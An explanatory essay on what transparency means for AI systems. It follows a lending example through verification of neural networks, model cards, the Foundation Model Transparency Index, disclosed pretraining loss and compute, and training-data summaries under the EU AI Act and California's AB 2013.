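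Sokol and Flach define explainability as a process in which someone comes to understand a system by reasoning about transparent insights into it, using background knowledge. In their example of decision trees, a person who knows how to read a small tree can do this reasoning herself. With a very large tree, many people need an algorithm to do it for them, for example by finding a similar case in a neighbouring branch that got a different result. If the tree was used to reject a loan application, the applicant might then learn that someone like her with no missed payments would have got the loan.

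Sokol and Flach put transparency, interpretability, comprehensibility and six other terms into one class of "properties" that convey information. They separate explainability from these terms but don't say how the terms differ from each other.

*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) argues that the public should be able to judge whether a system is justified. It objects that a letter giving a missed payment as the reason for a decision does not explain why missed payments should count at all. Such a letter may also hide discrimination. If a model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, for example, no explanation of a single decision will mention race. Conversely, an explanation that does mention race may make a decision look discriminatory even if the designers included race to make the model's errors fairer.

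They would instead have an organisation disclose three things about a system's design. For the lender, these might be:

- its goal, such as limiting losses from unpaid loans (value transparency)
- how it turned that goal into something measurable, such as counting a loan as unpaid after 90 days (translation transparency)
- how well the system achieves the goal, and how the lender tested this (performance transparency).

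Loi and colleagues argue that if a system's goals and performance are justifiable and the lender applies it consistently, every resulting decision is justified, even those based on wrong predictions. An applicant who was refused a loan she would have repaid may find this hard to accept. They argue from the standpoint of society, or of a regulator acting for it, while she may reasonably want to know whether the lender got her own case right. She could not learn from design publicity that her file contains someone else's missed payment.

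### One language model, several verdicts

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with an open-weight language model. The developer has published the model's parameters, or weights, and the code for running it, so anyone can download and use the model, but has not released the training data. The model reads each application and recommends whether to grant the loan. The lender tells outsiders only which model it uses.

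| Use of "transparency" | Is the model transparent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Availability to outsiders (Baum) | Yes about the weights, no about the training data and the model's role in the decision | Outsiders can download the weights but cannot get the rest |
| A model people can follow (Lipton, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues) | No | Nobody can work through billions of parameters by hand |
| Functional transparency (Creel) | No | Nobody knows the rules that the model has learned |
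| Run transparency (Creel) | Yes for an outsider's own run, no for the lender's | Outsiders can record what happens on their own computers but lack the lender's logs |
| Information for people who interact with the system (NIST) | Partly | The structure is public, but the applicant cannot find out who decided to use the model or how |
| Design publicity (Loi and colleagues) | No | The lender has not disclosed its goal, its measure of success or its test results |

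A law that told lenders to use only "transparent" models could allow a model with published weights because anyone can download it, or ban the same model because nobody can follow how it works. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts any model too complicated for humans to comprehend as a black box, so this model would be one even though its weights are published.

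Conversely, if the lender kept its model secret but published its goals, measures and test results, it would meet Loi and colleagues' standard without revealing anything about the model's parameters.

### How the meanings keep mixing

Researchers who borrow these terms often change them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits Lipton for the three levels, but describes algorithmic transparency as a mathematical process from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. Lipton applied the term to the learning algorithm. An open-weight language model arguably fits the newer description, since anyone can inspect every calculation, although the paper uses the term for much simpler models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had already made a similar change, describing algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how a model gets from its input to its output.

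In the book chapter *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) say that transparency primarily means disclosing a system's technical properties, which is close to Baum's use of the term. They then list Lipton's three levels as aspects of transparency, even though disclosing a neural network's properties does not enable anyone to simulate it. They later added footnotes to correct two other errors. They had presented another paper's definition of interpretability as a definition of explainability, and had put explainability instead of interpretability at the top of Lipton's scheme.

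Institutions also use "transparency" in different senses. A 2021 NIST draft defined it as a system's output being sufficient to evaluate compliance, which is very different from "what happened". The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, deliberately uses the word both for knowing why a model behaved as it did and for being open to inspection.

Two researchers can agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it is transparent. Hajo Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, suggests this is likely because writers use the word differently. Some apply it to a model and others to the computations that make up the model. Some also treat transparency as a property of the system, while others mean the situation of the people trying to know something about it.

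### Does an umbrella term help?

Sterz and colleagues want engineers to treat perspicuity as one class of requirements, which is practical because the qualities it covers depend on each other. The lender cannot explain an old decision without a log, and an auditor may be unable to use the log if nobody can interpret the model. A lender that orders explanations from its supplier but forgets about records may not notice they are missing until the first complaint arrives. Listing both under one heading would make it less likely to overlook either. Leue and colleagues add that software developers need shared standards, and that a uniform set of terms would make it easier to certify or audit explainable systems.

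The main objection to a single duty to be "perspicuous" is that it involves several tasks for different people and doesn't specify who must do which. The developer chooses whether to build a model that people can interpret, while the lender has to keep the logs and decides what to publish. A lender could claim to have fulfilled the duty by doing whichever task was cheapest. Cheon separates the question of who has a duty to make a system explicable from that of who should receive the explanation. In his view, only developers can make an algorithm explicable directly, but the organisations that commission it must ask them to, and regulators must see that it happens. He also argues that explanations help a loan officer to decide autonomously and give an applicant grounds for trusting the decision.

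An umbrella term can also make exceptions too broad. Cheon considers explicability a duty that other duties can sometimes outweigh. For example, a hospital may be justified in using a complex model whose reasoning nobody can follow if it diagnoses a disease more accurately than a simple one. That would excuse the hospital from interpretability, but not from recording which version of the model examined which patient or naming the person responsible for using it. If one term covered all these demands, the hospital might be excused from all of them.

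Perspicuity therefore works better as a checklist heading than as a requirement. The lender's contract with its supplier could have a section called "perspicuity", as long as each line named one quality and who must provide it. Lipton similarly asked researchers in 2016 to settle on a specific definition of interpretability before making claims about it.

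## What formal properties can be disclosed, and what do they tell outsiders?

Baum does not define "formal properties", which one could reasonably read in three ways. The narrowest reading covers a system's structure: its inputs, model type, parameters, threshold and objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to maximise or minimise. A broader reading adds measured behaviour, such as how often the system makes mistakes about women and about men. A third reading also includes proved behaviour, meaning facts about the outputs that follow mathematically from the structure.

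| Reading | What the lender could disclose | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The formula and the threshold of 40 | Recalculate scores that applicants have received |
| Measured behaviour | The share of reliable borrowers it would have refused, for women and for men | Run the formula on the same records, or on new ones |
| Proved behaviour | A guarantee that a missed payment never raises a score | Follow the proof, with the formula at hand |

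Anyone who worries about discrimination will want error rates more than the other two properties, though a mathematician might leave them out because they depend on who applies as well as on the formula.

The applicant can use the parameters and the threshold to check her refusal, but neither reveals the objective, which is what the formula was trained to predict. One lender might train its formula to predict who will repay, and another to predict who will be profitable. Both could publish a formula with four numbers in it, but the second lender might reject reliable people who pay off loans early and so pay little interest.

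### What the ISO/IEC standard lists

ISO/IEC's transparency standard, 12792, has a longer list. It distinguishes facts about a whole system from facts about a model inside it, and covers datasets separately. After some basic information, its headings are as follows.

| Level | Topic | Items |
|---|---|---|
| System | Organisational processes | Governance, management system, risk management, quality management |
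| System | Applicability | Intended purposes, capabilities, functional limitations, recommended uses, precluded uses |
| System | Technical characteristics | Expected inputs and outputs, production data, logging and storing, system decomposition, programming interface, human factors, deployment methods, configuration management |
| System | Access to internal elements | No further headings |
| System | Quality and performance | Verification and validation, runtime measurements, comparison with alternative systems |
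| Model | Usage and interplay | Processing the model performs, dependence on other models, coherence with the system's purposes |
| Model | Technical characteristics | Type of technology, features extracted from the input, algorithm, procedure for building the model, hyperparameters, input and output formats, hardware, computational costs, models in systems that keep changing |
| Model | Data used | No further headings |
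| Model | Functional correctness | No further headings |

The headings here cover both structure and measured behaviour. Neither proofs nor parameters have a separate heading, although a lender could report a proof under verification. The 15 points for a missed payment are a parameter and would probably go under access to internal elements. They don't belong with hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers in a network.

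The standard gives organisations a shared vocabulary. It explains what each item means and which readers might need it, but the lender could write something under every heading without disclosing its formula. An applicant who wants to know what a heading means can buy the standard from ISO/IEC for 181 Swiss francs.

### What error rates add

Suppose the lender looks up 1,000 women and 1,000 men who repaid earlier loans, and scores them with its formula. It finds that 200 of the women and 100 of the men score fewer than 40 points. The formula doesn't include sex, and nobody could have found this difference from its parameters alone. The difference might arise because more of the women had recently returned to work after having children and so had few years in their current job.

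An error rate like this can reveal a problem that the full formula does not show, but it needs careful labelling because there is more than one kind. Here it is the share of good borrowers whom the software would refuse, which is 20% for women. Another error rate is the share of approved borrowers who fail to repay, and a lender could look good on one and bad on the other. Both rates can change when different people start to apply, even if the formula stays the same.

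The lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends them money, so its repayment records contain few people like those it usually refuses. A published error rate might therefore be least reliable for these applicants, who care about it most.

The woman with 22 points cannot tell from a rate of 20% whether she is one of the reliable borrowers whom the software gets wrong.

### Proving something about every output

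A proof can cover every applicant, including those the lender has not tested. If an applicant misses one more payment while her job and income stay the same, her score always falls by 15, because the other terms in the score do not change. So a missed payment never raises anyone's score. A model with this kind of one-way relationship is *monotonic* in that input.

The formula can also be used to prove that certain applicants pass. An applicant with no missed payments and an income of €66,667 gets 20 + 3 × 6.6667 = 40 points even on her first day in a job, and a higher income or more years in the job can only add to that.

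The guarantee about missed payments helps an applicant who wants to dispute one on her record, because she knows that a correction cannot lower her score. She cannot learn from the guarantee how large the deduction is or whether it is fair. If the lender published the guarantee without the formula, she would have to trust the lender's claim, unless it used a cryptographic method to prove the claim without revealing the model.

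Neural networks are harder, because an input can push the output up along one path and down along another. Take a tiny network with inputs x1 and x2 and two artificial neurons, h1 and h2:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 + h2

Each neuron does a sum and replaces a negative result with zero. How large can the output get if both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6? Interval arithmetic answers this by passing ranges through the network in place of single numbers:

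1. x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.2.
2. x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2 and 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so h2 also lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The output is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

This is a certificate that no pair of inputs in the range can produce an output above 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2. When both neurons are above zero, the output is (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 × x1 − 1, which is at most 0.2. When only one is above zero, it contributes at most 0.2. Interval arithmetic gives a higher bound because it treats the neurons separately, using x2 = 0.4 to maximize h1 and x2 = 0.6 to maximize h2, though x2 cannot have both values at once.

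Engineers call such a certificate *sound* because it is never wrong, and *loose* because its bound is higher than necessary. It would prove that the network complies with a safety rule capping the output at 0.5. It could not prove compliance with a cap of 0.3, even though the network would comply. Random testing can instead underestimate the maximum output. It would never find an output above 0.2, but an outsider who had tried a million inputs could not be sure that the next one wouldn't produce a higher output than any seen so far.

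Cutting the range into pieces can tighten the bound. If x2's range is split into 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6, the same three steps give a maximum of 0.3 for each half. Four pieces lower the bound to 0.25. But halving each input's range once in a network with 100 inputs would produce 2^100 pieces, more than a million trillion trillion. Practical tools reduce the work by tracking how the neurons depend on the same inputs and by splitting only where it helps.

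Even a perfect bound explains little about a single output. When x1 and x2 are both 0.5, this network outputs 0. The certificate holds for that input, but someone who had only the certificate would not know that the output was 0 or why.

### How far verification scales

Researchers compare their tools each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. The organisers supply networks and properties in standard file formats and run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Each team must fix its tool's settings before it sees the final test problems. Eight teams took part in 2025, when the competition had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026), Ben Wooding announced that the seventh competition would take place in Lisbon in July 2026.

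The problems vary widely in size. One long-standing set uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons between its inputs and outputs. In 2022 the organisers included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it concerned changes to a single pixel. A tool can handle a large network if the question is narrow enough, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to what the tool has achieved.

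A related competition in 2026 tested four tools on systems in which a neural network controls a physical process. A proof about such a system has to cover both the network and the process, because each of the network's outputs changes its next input.

Large language models are far bigger than any of these networks, which is one obstacle. Another is that someone has to write the desired property as a statement about inputs and outputs. This is easy for "a rise in income never lowers the score" but not for "the chatbot gives sensible financial advice", and more computing power wouldn't make it easier.

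Robustness is a typical property in this field. An image classifier is robust if small changes to the pixels don't change its answer, even when that answer is wrong. For example, if a classifier mistakes a particular cat for a dog, a proof of robustness for that picture guarantees that it will make the same mistake when the picture is slightly brighter.

### Model cards and system cards

Most developers describe their systems in ordinary documents. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short report that accompanies a trained model. It covers the model's intended uses, the data used to train and test it, and its test results, broken down by group. The lender might use its card to disclose that nobody had tested the formula on self-employed people, and to give the error rates for women and men.

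A *system card* originally described a product, including the filters and instructions around its models. AI companies now also use the name for the long safety reports they publish with a new model. The term overlaps with *model card*, which Google still uses for its document about Gemini 4 Argon, one of its latest models.

Outsiders can use these documents to check popular forecasts of AI progress, as Naam (2026) did in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* with that card and figures from OpenAI. A model's "task horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark tests were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI had measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap presumably arises because daily work in a company is messier than a benchmark. Outsiders could not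 have known the size of the gap without the companies' figures.

Some recent disclosures concern a developer more than any one model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three things: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic gives its own current figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements from inside the company.

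### What the Transparency Index found

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have compared what companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. Their latest comparison, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information by hand and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

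The average score on the Index was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, these two companies disclose nothing about the data behind their models, the risks, or what they do to reduce them.

Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points for disclosing information about the model itself, which includes basic formal properties such as its size, its architecture and the kinds of input it accepts. A lender that bought a model from one of these companies could not tell applicants how big the model was.

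Publishing a model's parameters did not guarantee a high score on the Index. The five companies with open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight without, but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26. Much of the information the Index covers, such as where the data came from, is not in the weights.

The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025 for the first time, adding new topics and demanding more useful information for some of the old ones, so a company could have published exactly what it did the year before and lost points. The drop in participation is better evidence of a decline than the scores are. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

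*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that big developers disclose enough to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one, since the five in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. This explanation fits the scores, but five companies are a small sample.

Nathan Lambert, Hailey Schoelkopf and colleagues argued in 2023 that the Index's first edition put openly released research models at a disadvantage because many indicators suited companies that sell a product. The total out of 100 also gives equal weight to unlike things, so the architecture indicator is more useful than the total to a reader who cares only about architecture. The scores go out of date quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models its scores are based on, including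 OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

If an IBM model helped to reject someone's application, the applicant could find out a good deal about the model, but she could not learn from any of the 95 points which words in her application had counted against her.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a pretraining *loss*, a measurement that AI companies normally keep secret. Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. One takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, then averages the results. If a model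 gave two such tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the negative logarithms would be 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss would be 1.04.

In *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, Aubard (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that OpenAI did not name. Undoing the logarithm gives typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

OpenAI disclosed losses for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Researchers at METR used these losses to calculate a rate of change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the points. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*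 (2026) reports that METR's ratio ranged from four to ten, depending on how it fitted the trend.

Anyone can redo this arithmetic, but checking the losses would require OpenAI's unreleased base models and private code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he points out that OpenAI admits the sample is small, and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

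A model's loss per token depends on how it splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 10. If one divides the sentence into 10 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0. If the other divides it into 13, its loss per token is 0.77, even though its predictions are no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a direct comparison would unfairly favor Anthropic.

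The comparison matters because OpenAI hopes to base safety rules on it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies promise not to cross certain limits on loss and other measurements until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. He acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it.

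Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and his own company's training loss curves. Outsiders learned more than the trend from these curves. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) identified three unreleased models on the chart, the latest clearly more capable than anything Anthropic was selling.

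Kaplan objects that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
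| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is not the most capable. The sevenfold change is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up, but much weaker evidence that its products improved seven times as fast. According to Techkoll, two broader capability indices show no matching break. METR's researchers suggest, as a hypothesis, that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, which could hide the break.

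Loss is a model's average error in predicting a body of text, measured before the training that turns the model into a chatbot. If the chatbot gives someone wrong advice about a loan, outsiders cannot use the published figure to find out why.

### Anthropic's training compute

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of how much computing power, or compute, Anthropic uses had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

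Outsiders could easily misjudge how much computation went into training a model. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by 6. For an imaginary model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10^25 operations. When a company publishes neither number, outsiders have to guess both. If each guess is twice the true value, the estimate is four times too high, at 2.4 × 10^26, and the model appears to be above 10^26 when it is actually below.

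Kaplan's disclosure only narrows the possibilities, because "most" leaves room for exceptions and the true figures could be far below the upper limit of 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the limit includes the training after pretraining. A commenter there guesses that the larger Mythos and Fable models exceeded the limit and that some of the Opus models stayed below it, but readers cannot confirm this.

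The figure matters to people who write rules, but it cannot help anyone understand a particular answer from Claude, since the compute went into all its answers alike. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, relays Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's view that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That belief is hard to test, because the competitors mostly keep their compute secret.

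## What can outsiders learn from disclosed training data?

People outside a company usually ask one of four questions about a model's training data. A novelist might ask whether the developer copied her books, and a patient might ask whether his medical details are in the data. A loan applicant might ask whether the lender's records include enough borrowers like her. Anyone comparing chatbots should ask about *test contamination*, which occurs when the training data contain a test's questions, so a model can score well by recalling the answers.

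The table lists five forms of disclosure, roughly from the least revealing to the most, and what each one can settle.

| Form | Copyright | Personal data | Representativeness | Test contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative summary | Whether the data include protected works at all | Whether they include personal information at all | Main languages and regions | Almost nothing |
| Datasheet | Licences and terms of use | How the creators collected the data, and whether people consented | Shares of different groups, if the creators counted them | Known overlaps, if the creators looked for them |
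| List of sources | Which websites or collections to suspect | Which sites might have exposed someone's details | Which kinds of source the developer used | Whether a site that hosts the test is on the list |
| Searchable index | Whether a particular passage occurs | Whether a particular name or address occurs | How often chosen words occur | Whether a test question occurs word for word |
| Full dataset | Altered copies as well, but not whether the copying was lawful | Details nobody thought to search for, but not consent | Anything one can count | Reworded questions as well |

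A *datasheet* answers a standard set of questions about one dataset. Timnit Gebru, Jamie Morgenstern and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the sheets that come with electronic components. The questions cover why the dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. The lender's datasheet might show that the repayment records leave out everyone the lender refused.

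A list of sources can lead people to suspect that their work was used for training, but it seldom lets them confirm it. A novelist who blogs on a listed platform, for example, still does not know whether the developer copied her page. She could find out from a searchable index of the data. In 2023, Alex Reisner of The Atlantic published a search tool that let authors look for their work in Books3, a collection of more than 180,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. An author who found nothing knew only that her books were not in that collection.

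Outsiders who have the full dataset still need a good description of it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks access to data above documentation, but some facts about the supply chain are not in the data. Someone with all the lender's records could not tell whether the borrowers had agreed to the records being used for training, or what the people who labelled the data earned. False statements about such facts may be discovered only if a worker or supplier complains.

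A released dataset can also be incomplete. If the lender releases 10,000 records, statistical tests can help an outsider check whether it trained its model on them. Shen and colleagues point out that it is much harder to check whether the lender also trained on other records, unless one already knows which records to look for.

### The European Union's template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including free and open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The form covers every stage of training and combines a narrative summary with a partial list of sources.

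| Part of the template | What the provider has to state |
|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model, release date in the EU, types of data, rough amount of each, latest collection date, languages |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, general description of the others |
| Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from rightsholders, and of what type; names of other private datasets only if they are publicly known |
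| Scraped data | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that copy web pages), collection period, kinds of website, list of the largest domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated training data |
| Other data | Description of anything else, such as books it scanned itself |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs from text and data mining, and how it removed illegal content |

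A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider uses. Suppose a provider uses three public text datasets with 900, 80 and 20 billion tokens. The threshold is 3% of 1,000 billion, or 30 billion, so the provider must name the two larger datasets and can describe the smallest in general terms.

For scraped data, the provider must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them. If it scraped a million domains, it would list 100,000. A small or medium-sized company need only list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so it would list 1,000. The novelist's website is unlikely to be on either list. The rule applies only to what the provider scraped itself or had others scrape for it. If it downloads Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, it has to name the archive but none of the websites in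 it.

The amounts are vaguer still. For text there are three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A model trained on 2 billion tokens falls in the same range as one trained on 9 trillion, which is 4,500 times as much text. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the European Commission for weakening the think tank's proposals, which called for precise figures on the size and composition of datasets. The Commission deliberately left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets.

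The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers must publish a new model's summary by the day they release it in the EU. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a provider has filled in the form properly, but it will not check whether the training data contained a particular book. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rightsholders who ask about domains missing from the list.

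### The summaries that companies published

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) could find only four public summaries of training content, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, they assessed these four and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 against 242 criteria. They use "transparency" to mean that a document is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" to mean that people can find and understand it.

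| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft's document lacked whole sections. Where the template has a question about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

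A provider can score high without telling outsiders much. Bria AI states that it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail, and the scoring skips questions that do not apply. The scores therefore measure how well a provider filled in the form more than how much the form reveals.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. Maynard, who compiles them into a dataset for comparison, had counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers before Anthropic and Mistral used the template. By 7 August 2026 there were 39, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The Lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had graded 38 of them, with an average of C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

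Some gaps would matter to the novelist. Most providers named Common Crawl but not the version they used, so she cannot check whether it contained her website. No provider listed the domains it had crawled. Some, including Mistral, did not give the names of their crawlers, which site owners need to block them. The summary for xAI's Grok listed no measures to remove child sexual abuse material.

The number of missing summaries is easier to dispute. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that Sol might not need its own if Luna is its base model. The Commission's notice allows several models to share a summary if the content would be identical, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is true of Sol and Luna. The gap is clearer for Chinese companies, since the Lab found a summary from only one, MiniMax.

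The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### California's AB 2013 and the xAI case

California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets since 1 January 2026. It applies to systems open to Californians, even free ones, and goes back to releases from 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics, which fall into four groups:

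- where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include synthetic data
- what types of data there are, how many data points (a range is enough), and how they serve the system's purpose
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information
- when the developer collected and first used the data, and how and why it cleaned them.

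Unlike the EU, California does not provide a template or require developers to list domains. Its law also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes what OpenAI posted, most of which the novelist could have guessed. The company uses public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and it began collecting data around 2018.

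Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. If so, California would have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary, which is an easier test to meet than the strict one xAI wanted.

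Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. On vagueness, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech grounds, because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

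California's lawyers argue that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a trade secret it would have to publish. But the more general the summaries are, the harder it is for the state to show that they help anyone. When the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The lower court has paused its proceedings in the meantime, but developers still have to publish their summaries.

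### What independent audits found

A developer can fill in a form honestly and still be wrong, because the data's suppliers may have labelled it badly. In 2023 Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets for training language models to their origins. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the licences were missing, and the error rate was above 50%. A developer who copied a licence from such a site into its summary could easily and unknowingly mislead a rightsholder.

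The Initiative's next audit, in 2024, covered 14,000 web domains behind three public training sets. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to copy. Within a year, owners had used these files to forbid crawling of more than 5% of the text in C4, a widely used set of web pages. The share was more than 28% among C4's most important and best-maintained sources. The missing Common Crawl versions matter because a website that allowed crawling in 2023 may have forbidden it in 2024.

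Other audits needed the data themselves, not just a summary. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, whose creators had removed pages containing words from a blocklist. Dodge's team found that the filter had removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American English, compared with about 6% of those it labelled as White American English. They also searched C4 for the answers to standard tests and found between 2% and 25% of them, depending on the test.

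In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5 billion links to images. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the non-profit behind the list, took it offline and later released a cleaned version. Thiel could run this check because LAION had published the links, but nobody outside xAI can do the same for Grok's training data.

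These audits mostly cover public datasets, which may not be typical of the data companies keep secret. A company might license its secret data properly and filter it better, or it might take more risks because outsiders can't inspect it.

### Matching an output to its training data

Open training data can also help explain what a model produces. OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu, Taylor Blanton and colleagues released in 2025, searches a chatbot's training data for phrases from its answers. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes both its models and their training data.

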